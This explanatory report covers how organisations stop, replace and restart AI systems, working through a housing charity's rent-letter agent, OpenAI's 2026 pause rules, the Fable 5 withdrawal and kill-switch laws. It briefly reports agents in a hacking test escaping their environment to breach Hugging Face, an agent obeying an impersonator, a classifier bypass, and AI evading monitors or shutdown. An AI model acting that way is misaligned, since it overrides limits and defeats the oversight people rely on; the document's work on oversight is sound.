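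The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 points.

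The study's design can't establish that the doctors had lost some of their skill. The researchers used existing records, and only the use of AI in later examinations was randomised, not whether patients came before or after its arrival. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. The centres carried out about 1,380 examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, which is below the original rate without it, so the patients or the workload may have changed as well.

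If the AI did cause the fall, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have become used to waiting for the computer to point one out. Deployers need to know which happened, because a habit of attention may come back after a few days of practice, while a lost skill needs retraining. In either case, the study measured how doctors performed on days without AI, which is how they would have to work after a shutdown.

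Evidence from programmers is less worrying. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment, comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries before and after it began. They used records from GitHub, a site where people store and share code.

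Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), covered more than 8,000 users. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. The revised version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covered more than 36,000 users, measured code quality as well as quantity, and separated users by experience. The large general fall was no longer the main result. After the ban, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

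People still cite the 50% figure, but the revised result is more reliable. It suggests that beginners may have been using ChatGPT in ways that slowed them down or introduced errors. However, GitHub records show only part of a programmer's work, and many of the Italians in the sample may not have used ChatGPT, which would make the effect on those who did hard to see.

The first version also found that Italians turned to tools for getting around the block. Similarly, if an organisation shuts down its official assistant, employees could paste client records into personal accounts instead. After Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, former US cybersecurity official Camille Stewart Gloster warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that blunt restrictions could "push workarounds into less transparent channels".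 More than a hundred technology executives also complained that the ban had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. These are the opinions of people with an interest in access, and the article gives no figures for work lost.

### What a working fallback needs

The charity needs staff to keep practising how to answer tenants without the assistant, because people who joined after it arrived may never have learned. It could switch the assistant off for one day a month and have caseworkers answer tenants themselves, which would also show how long the work takes. The Polish study is too weak to establish how often they should practise, so the charity should adjust the schedule based on the mistakes it sees.

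The staff also need current records they can read without the AI system. If the agent's memory holds the only list of tenants expecting a plumber, disabling its account hides the list just when a caseworker needs it. A daily export to a spreadsheet would solve this, provided it includes unfinished work and promises as well as completed jobs and the agent's account can't alter it.

The fallback must have enough capacity for the full load. The assistant answers 60 questions a day, which would take a caseworker eight hours at eight minutes each. If the staff can spare only two hours a day, they will answer 15 questions and leave 45, so after four days 180 questions will be waiting. The charity can bring in more people or decide beforehand which questions can wait. It should also expect extra calls from tenants who want to know why the assistant is unavailable.

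Waymo's remote staff illustrate how a fallback that is adequate on ordinary days can fail in an emergency. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company employed 70 of them for about 3,000 cars. This can work when only a few cars need help at once. But suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes two minutes, so they can answer 35 a minute. If 100 requests a minute come in, 650 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last in line will wait almost 19 minutes more. Waymo says it can add staff as demand rises, but it declined to give city officials details. Smith adds that sorting and assigning requests poorly can lengthen delays beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

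If an organisation doesn't provide enough fallback capacity, someone else may have to. San Francisco's emergency workers moved at least two of the stalled cars, and the head of the city's emergency department complained that they had become "default roadside assistance". If the charity's assistant goes down on a Saturday, tenants with burst pipes may call the fire service. A small organisation can also remove its fallback before needing it, as the US charity behind the Tessa chatbot did in 2023 when it decided to close its staffed helpline.

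Finally, the people affected need an accurate notice explaining that the service has stopped, what to do instead and when they will hear more. In Wuhan, one passenger saw a message on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. In San Francisco, a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's line for emergency services. The charity should write its notice in advance, include a telephone number that somebody will answer, and make sure staff can publish it without the system they have just switched off. Tenants halfway through reporting a repair need a separate message, because they may believe a plumber is already on the way.

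### Substitutes from the same provider

A second AI model is an attractive fallback because it needs few extra staff, but it may fail at the same time as the first. The June 2026 government directive covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Perez describes as the same model with different safeguards. A company that had chosen one as the fallback for the other lost both on the same day.

Suppose each of two assistants is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both will be down at the same time 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If they share a provider that causes half of each one's outages, both will be down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If the charity paid for a second assistant expecting independent failures, it would be without both for at least 50 times as long as it expected.

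The connection may not be obvious, because two vendors can build their products on the same provider's model. Models from different providers may also run in the same company's data centres, or the charity's staff may reach both through one login service. A deployer should ask each vendor which model the product uses, who hosts it, and what the product would switch to if that model became unavailable. The contractor should also test the substitute beforehand. A telephone rota and a printed list of tenants avoid most of these shared weaknesses, although an internet phone line will still fail if the office loses its connection.

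## Who may stop a system, on what evidence, and who may restart it

Even with a working switch and a good fallback, the charity could leave a faulty agent running if the caseworker who spots the trouble doesn't know whether she is allowed to stop it. Perez argues that stopping depends on institutions as well as engineering, and breaks it into four questions: what people can interrupt, who has the authority to interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. These questions have fairly settled answers for older machines, but an ordinary AI deployer may never have discussed them.

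| Question | Escalator | Refinery | The charity's rent-letter agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The moving steps, at once and usually safely | The process, in a set order | The mailbox, the agent's account and its schedule, but not the provider's model |
| Who has authority? | Anyone present | Mainly the operator in charge of the unit | Nobody in particular, until the charity decides |
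| What evidence is enough? | A danger that anyone can see | A reading beyond a limit that engineers set in advance | Whatever convinces the person who notices |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any bystander's | That of trained operators and regulators | Tenants and caseworkers see the harm, but the contractor and provider know the system |

### The four questions for a deployer

The charity's staff can stop only some parts of the system themselves, so its plan should start with those parts and give a telephone number to call for the rest.

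The person with the authority to stop a system is often not the person who is able to do it. The charity's administrator can disable the agent's account but may think she needs the director's approval, while the director can approve a stop but has no password. California dealt with a similar gap after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Any refinery employee may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. That division suits a plant where an abrupt stop is dangerous. Disconnecting a mailbox is much safer, so the charity can let any caseworker order a disconnection and require the administrator to carry it out before asking why.

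Perez finds that AI rules often let a company judge for itself whether its system has become dangerous enough to stop. The charity has the same problem if it relies on its contractor, who may lose money or reputation by admitting a fault. Everyone needs to agree in advance on a trigger, meaning the evidence or event that will justify a stop, and the charity's own staff must be able to observe it.

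Tenants will often be the first to know that a letter is wrong, so their reports have to reach someone who can act. Tenants also need a reply. In 2013, smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park station and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so, and about thirteen people climbed out onto the track. A tenant who reports a wrong letter and hears nothing may well not bother to report the next one.

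### Missed stops and false stops

People may fail to stop a machine even when the stop button works and anyone may press it. Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Reminding people takes little effort, though one later case can't prove that the campaign worked.

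Publicizing a stop control can also encourage false stops, shutdowns made when nothing is seriously wrong. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The choice of trigger sets the balance between the two errors. Suppose the charity stops its agent when a certain number of tenants complain in one day that they have already paid. Even when the agent is working properly, an average of one tenant a day makes this complaint by mistake. If these complaints arrive at random, a trigger of three complaints would cause a false stop on about 8% of days, or about 20 times in a working year of 250 days. A trigger of five would cause about one false stop a year. But during a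 real fault that brings in two complaints an hour, the fifth complaint arrives an hour after the third on average, and the agent sends another 40 wrong letters in that hour.

At the earlier figures of £60 an hour for manual work, £120 for a restart and £10 for each wrong letter, a one-hour false stop costs £180 and the extra hour of a real fault costs £400. The lower trigger would save money only if the charity had about nine or more real faults a year. This calculation leaves out the chance that someone loses their home because of a wrong letter, which would favour the lower trigger.

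Better evidence can reduce both needless shutdowns and late ones. If a charity's staff count only complaints from tenants who can show a receipt, most of the mistaken complaints drop out, and the charity can reasonably stop the system after two.

### Many people to stop, few to restart

There is good reason to let many people stop the agent but only one or two restart it. If a caseworker disconnects the mailbox by mistake, some letters are late and someone reconnects it after a check. But if she reconnects a faulty agent, wrong letters start going out again, perhaps after everyone has stopped looking for them.

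Suppose instead that only the director may order a stop, and she is in meetings for five hours. In that time the agent sends 200 wrong letters, which cost the charity £2,000, as much as eleven false stops of an hour each. If letting more people order a stop prevents one such delay a year, the charity can tolerate almost one false stop a month.

However, making a system easy to stop also makes misuse more likely. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay. Railways fine people for this and have also limited what the alarm does. On current trains, pulling it between stations alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform and let passengers off safely.

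The charity can also limit what its easy stop covers, so that a caseworker can halt rent letters but not reports of gas leaks. It can have staff use their own logins, which discourages pranks because the log records who acted. It should not punish honest mistakes, or staff will hesitate to stop the system when the danger is real.

A stranger may also try to use the stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because someone had changed their display name to match the owner's. The stop should therefore be a control outside the agent that verifies the requester's identity, rather than a message anyone can type into the chat. Tenants can report a fault without being able to operate the stop.

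### OpenAI's response rules of August 2026

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious scanning inside its research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the scanning to a hacking test in which agents were using a software service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, and they kept using it until it failed on 4 July.

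The company announced stricter rules on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and added details in the technical report eight days later:

- Automated monitors examine what models do with tools and, where available, their written reasoning. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor picks up concerning activity.
- The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
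- OpenAI is working on a system that will terminate tests automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.
- A new protocol will specify who decides on pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart.

If the teams used both half-hours in full, the pause would come an hour after the monitor first detected the activity. In July, staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to make the first stop. The rules cover training and tests in which OpenAI's more powerful models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a small deployer could hardly copy the whole arrangement.

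OpenAI says the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this assessment after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Forlini also points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

Whether the pause rule helps depends on what staff count as a false alarm. On 27 June they correctly identified the source of the activity, and could have called it normal behaviour for a hacking test. The rule would have helped only if they had also asked whether the agents had crossed a forbidden boundary. A familiar explanation can also be wrong. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed pressure alarms to a long-standing condensate problem, but the cause was a toxic chemical, whose release killed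 four workers.

### Making stopping the default

OpenAI's pause rule requires staff to pause unless they have a reason to continue, whereas most organisations continue by default. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when nobody can explain an alarm in time.

Suppose an organisation has 100 alarms a year, of which 5 are real. Within half an hour, its staff confirm 2 real ones, clear 70 false ones and remain unsure about 28, including the other 3 real ones. If they let the system run when they are unsure, they make no false stops but miss three real faults. Stopping it whenever they are unsure catches all five faults but causes 25 false stops. Those false stops may be worth accepting when a pause means losing a few hours of testing and a missed fault could lead to a break-in at another company. Staff who can investigate faster will make fewer false stops without missing more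 faults.

Victorian railways used the same principle. If a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail that went off under the wheels of the next train. According to Perez, the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required a driver who heard the explosion to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

The charity can do something similar by giving its agent a permission that expires. Suppose the permission to send letters lapses at 6 p.m. on Friday, and a caseworker renews it on Monday after reading a sample. The weekend fault described earlier would then produce no letters before Monday, instead of 2,424. But the caseworker may start renewing the permission out of habit, without reading the sample. An expiring permission also needs a fallback for urgent work such as gas-leak reports.

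### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government had to settle questions of authority and evidence during an emergency. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It had also released Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling dangerous hacking.

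Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reconstructs the first days from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter that followed.

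| Date in 2026 (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon shares its report with officials |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, according to an Anthropic source |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
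| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

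Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). Media reports also mentioned concerns about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a threat because none reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated and could have avoided the order by fixing it or pausing access. If the bypass really did expose such a powerful hacking tool, a serious attack could have occurred before officials had proof of harm.

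Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and nobody had shown that the technique had led to harm. In later tests, less capable models also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

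Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, denies that there was any jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down. In thezvi's view, officials need the power to demand a withdrawal for good reason and deserve some deference when they assert an emergency.

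Regulators sometimes stop a system before they know the cause of a problem. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, when everyone could see the harm. With Fable 5, the harm was only possible, though potentially large. The government published no specific finding that outsiders could check, so it is hard to judge from public evidence whether stopping Fable 5 was justified.

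The scope is easier to criticise. The concern was about hacking and the directive was about foreigners, but an American using Fable 5 to edit a letter also lost access. A stop can only be as narrow as the distinctions the system can make. If the charity's agent doesn't record which office each letter comes from, a fault in one office's rent records will force the charity to stop letters from every office.

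The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. Under this measure, the dispute over Fable 5 would have been largely about the first score. People could still disagree about a score, but they would know which test might settle it.

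The models returned in stages. Mythos 5 went first to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Deployers therefore got back a system that behaved differently. A contractor who had used Fable 5 for the charity would need to test it again before relying on it.

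### What to write down before an emergency

The charity can settle most of these matters on one page, with a printed copy in the office. At a minimum, it should contain:

- The name and telephone number of the person in charge of stops and restarts, and of a deputy. If each can be reached 80% of the time, at least one will be available 96% of the time, provided they don't take the same holidays. The page should also say that any caseworker may stop the letters without asking either of them.
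- The triggers, such as two tenants with receipts, one letter containing another tenant's details, or a serious warning from the provider that nobody can rule out within 30 minutes.
- Emergency contacts at the contractor, the vendor or provider, and the mail company, with account numbers and the hours when someone answers.
- A log of who noticed the problem and when, what they stopped, who decided and why. Staff should keep it where the agent can't alter it.
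- A list of whom to notify, including tenants, staff, trustees and any authority that must know, with a person responsible for each and a deadline.
- The conditions for a restart, and the name of the person who approves it.

Restart conditions should specify evidence rather than a date. The 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months, until the regulator approved software changes, and each aircraft had to receive the required corrections before flying again. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in early July, it had closed only the weakness it knew about, and agents soon found another. After the larger stop later that month, OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another case, in which the company paused internal access to a model after it failed in ways that existing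 tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures.

The charity's contractor can do the same with the 144 wrong letters from the weekday fault. The contractor disconnects the mailbox and runs the repaired agent on those tenants' records as they stood that day. The agent should write to none of them. The test also needs tenants who do owe rent, because otherwise an agent that never writes to anyone would pass. Some new cases, such as part payments, would help show whether the repair works beyond the cases that failed.

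If the agent passes, it can return to work in steps. At first it only drafts letters, and a caseworker approves each one. Then it sends a tenth of them by itself, then half, then all. As a rule of thumb, someone who checks *n* letters and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 ÷ *n*, so checking 300 letters without finding an error suggests a rate below 1%. The agent writes about 300 letters a day at full volume, but would need nearly two working weeks to send that many at a tenth of the volume, so the charity may prefer to check most of them while a caseworker is still approving every draft. The person named on the page should approve each step, since the contractor has an interest in declaring the job finished. If a wrong letter goes out at any step, the agent goes back to drafting.

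## What laws and standards require

Perez examined forty sets of rules on AI, including statutes from several continents, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Some of the seven are weak. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

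Three of the seven laws provide a way to stop a running AI system: the EU's AI Act, a South Korean law and a Vietnamese law. The other four act on a service or on someone's use of it. The UK had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so a charity based there has no such law at home.

### The EU's AI Act

The Act's duties on stopping apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A product that ranks job applicants is probably high-risk, but an agent that only sends rent reminders probably isn't. The Act sets no minimum size for a deployer. The definition quoted by VDE, a German engineering association, covers any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

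Suppose a housing charity in Ireland buys such a product. The Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market the system's "provider". For a finished product, this is usually the vendor, even if another company made the model.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight, requires a vendor supplying an AI system to a charity to let the charity's overseers halt it in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a tool that only produces a list may need fewer controls than one that takes actions. The vendor can build the controls into the product or describe measures for the charity to carry out itself, so a buyer should ask which it is getting.

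The Commission's *Article 26* requires the charity to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. Suppose its recruiter notices that the product gives low scores to everyone who has taken parental leave, although the charity has followed the instructions. If this gives the charity reason to think that the product may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the vendor and the national authority without undue delay, even if it has not found the cause.

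The Commission's *Article 20* then requires the vendor to investigate immediately, with the charity where appropriate. If the vendor has reason to think the product breaks the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall the product and inform deployers. The vendor could correct the product by restoring an earlier version that complied with the Act, but none of the three articles requires it to keep one. The Act therefore requires the deployer to shut the product down but lets the vendor decide whether to roll it back.

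Perez points out several weaknesses. The charity must monitor the product against the vendor's own instructions, and the Act gives it no independent means of finding hidden faults. The parties must notify one another, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. Public authorities cannot operate the stop button. They can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, but the company may have up to fifteen working days to comply.

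A small deployer can take on the vendor's duties without realising it. If a charity put its own name on the product and shared it with other charities, the EU AI Act could treat the charity as the new provider. The original company would owe the charity information and reasonable technical access, but the charity would be responsible for correcting or disabling software it could not change.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products. Under the previous schedule, the whole Act would have applied by 2 August 2027.

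The high-risk rules are more lenient for older systems. If the vendor puts the recruitment product on the market in November 2027, the rules will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The charity could therefore use the product for years without a legal right to a stop button, so it would be wise to ask for one in the purchase contract. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

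### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US law creates a power specifically for stopping a running AI system. The directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 was an export-control measure. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July 2026, would fill part of this gap.

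The bill applies to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices for cloud computing. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year, taking into account the cost to small businesses. The bill exempts organisations that use or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes.

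A company above both thresholds would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. It would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

The bill also describes a graded response to a credible risk. The company might slow the system, restrict one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. That last option is the bill's only reference to rollback. The provision is weaker than the rest of the bill because the Secretary would have to consider requiring graded measures but could decide against it. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

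The Secretary could order a company to act only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means one of the following:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
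- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

The Fable 5 withdrawal would probably not have qualified, because officials feared what people might do with the model rather than something it had already done. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered that incident, even though the agents had left the test environment.

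A company that received an order would have to preserve the model file and the system's operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. Officials would then check this, for example through an audit or an on-site inspection. This goes further than most of the rules Perez examined, and none of the other proposals requires a company to preserve the model and its records.

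The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and 60 days from the order to petition a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the request. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company that used the full 48 hours might wait seven days for an answer. If the charity's assistant depended on that company's model, its fallback would have to last at least those seven days, during which tenants would send 420 questions.

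Violating an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. Defying an order for a week could therefore cost up to $140 million, which is more than a quarter of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold, but about one day's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion.

The bill is not law. When Perez described it in October 2026, it had one co-sponsor and was with a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In California, Governor Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch, one of several recent proposals that Feldgoise and colleagues refer to. Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* that the UK government rejected a similar demand that month because Britain "cannot simply turn AI off".

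### South Korea, Vietnam and voluntary standards

South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization allows the head of any central government agency to require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Because the law mentions users, a small organisation could receive an order directly. However, the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so a company without one might still receive an order.

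Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no dedicated body is responsible for using it. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown but adds no power to stop a running system. Vietnam's law assigns responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

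The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for organisations to have and apply mechanisms to "supersede, disengage or deactivate" AI systems. "Disengage" and "deactivate" describe a shutdown. "Supersede" could include rollback, though an organisation might also meet it by handing the system's work to people.

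The non-binding guidance in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, includes a rollback plan and support for turning features off. In its internal standard, Microsoft asks developers to describe both and to state how long each takes to reach every endpoint. A charity with no engineers can ask its vendor for the same information and keep it with its emergency contacts.

| Rule | Legal force | Shutdown or rollback | What reaches a small deployer |
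|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Shutdown; rollback is one possible correction | Duties to oversee, suspend and report, if its system is high-risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Shutdown; officials must consider rollback | No duties, but its supplier's model might stop |
| South Korea's informatization law | Binding | Shutdown | Possibly a direct order |
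| Vietnam's AI law | Binding | Shutdown, though a fix could include rollback | Mainly the loss of a suspended product |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 | Voluntary | Shutdown, and arguably rollback | Questions to ask a vendor |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary guidance | Both | Questions to ask a vendor |

### What the rules leave out

An order to stop the charity's model would not by itself halt work already with the contractor and the mail company. All three companies would have to act, and Perez found no rule that obliges companies sharing a deployment to cooperate on a stop. None of the forty provided for stopping a system at several points at once or specified which to stop first. No rule in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply.

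Most of the rules don't specify what people must preserve when they stop a system, although a 2026 Chinese measure requires companies to store records when they stop certain human-like chatbots over a major security threat. None of the rules specifies who may approve a restart or what evidence they need, so the restart conditions on the charity's page go further than the law.

Companies' own policies do not fill these gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published commitments to delay or withhold advanced models in some circumstances, but Perez found nothing in them on how to stop a model that people are already using.

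The rules also give little weight to what affected people know. Under the EU AI Act, a person can complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. A tenant with a receipt proving that a system made an error still has no legal way to get the system stopped.

### Whether governments should be able to order a shutdown

*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords have called for emergency powers to protect Britain's national security. The campaign group ControlAI worked with an MP on a proposal that would let a minister order data centres in the UK to shut down in an AI emergency (*UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*). People who favour such a power can point out that a company earning money from a system is a poor judge of whether to stop it. Some emergencies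 also require several companies to act, and one of them may refuse. When the Conficker computer worm spread from 2008, security companies and internet registries contained it through voluntary cooperation. A participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

The UK government objects that blocking a dangerous model in Britain achieves little if people can still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). British organisations would also still depend on foreign technology, which is part of the problem in Kelly's headline. Officials may misjudge the danger because they rely heavily on what developers tell them, and an attacker might impersonate an official. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broad shutdowns can cause more disruption.

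The objection about foreign models is strongest when the danger comes from people who can switch to another supplier. If a particular system is malfunctioning in a data centre within the government's reach, stopping it would end at least some of the harm, so the objection is weaker.

The risk of misuse or error depends partly on how a law limits the power to order a shutdown. Perez proposes that each order should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons, set conditions for restarting, and expire after a short period unless officials show that it is still necessary. Perez also proposes a prompt review for affected parties. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for a review but sets no expiry date or restart conditions, so a charity whose supplier received an order would not know how long it had to manage without the model.

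## How likely a shutdown is to work when it is needed

A stop button may do nothing when a charity's caseworker presses it, even if the charity's contract provides for the button and she is allowed to use it. The button probably worked when the contractor installed it, but nobody uses an emergency control in ordinary work, so it can break without anyone noticing.

### Failure on demand

Safety engineers measure the risk that a shutdown will fail as its "probability of failure on demand", the probability that a safety function cannot do its job in an emergency. The term comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of university teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, also defines it as the average share of time the function is out of order. A switch that is broken for 36 days a year has a failure probability of about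 10%, whether or not an emergency happens that year.

One example is a storage tank. An ordinary control system regulates the filling, and a separate sensor and valve cut off the flow if that system fails. If the separate valve seizes up, the tank still works normally, perhaps for years, but it overflows the first time the control system fails.

*Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes "safe" failures from "dangerous" ones. A safe failure causes a false stop, which everyone notices. A dangerous failure prevents the stop from working. If the equipment cannot detect the fault itself, the fault stays hidden until someone tests the stop or needs it. The longer the stop goes untested, the more likely it is to have such a fault.

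### How the time between tests affects the risk

Let λ be the rate of hidden failures per year and τ the time between tests in years. Suppose each test finds any fault and someone repairs it at once, so the switch certainly works just after a test. If it is equally likely to break at any moment, the probability that it has broken by time t is:

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

An emergency could come at any point between two tests, so the failure probability is the average of F(t) over the whole interval:

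P = (1 ÷ τ) × ∫ F(t) dt, from 0 to τ = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) ÷ (λτ)

When λτ is small, F(t) is very close to λt, which is a straight line rising from zero to λτ. The average height of such a line is half its final height, which gives the approximation that engineers commonly use:

P ≈ λτ ÷ 2

Suppose the charity's switch breaks without anyone noticing once every five years on average, so λ is 0.2. The administrator's password might expire, the vendor might move the button to a different screen, or the only employee who knows the procedure might leave.

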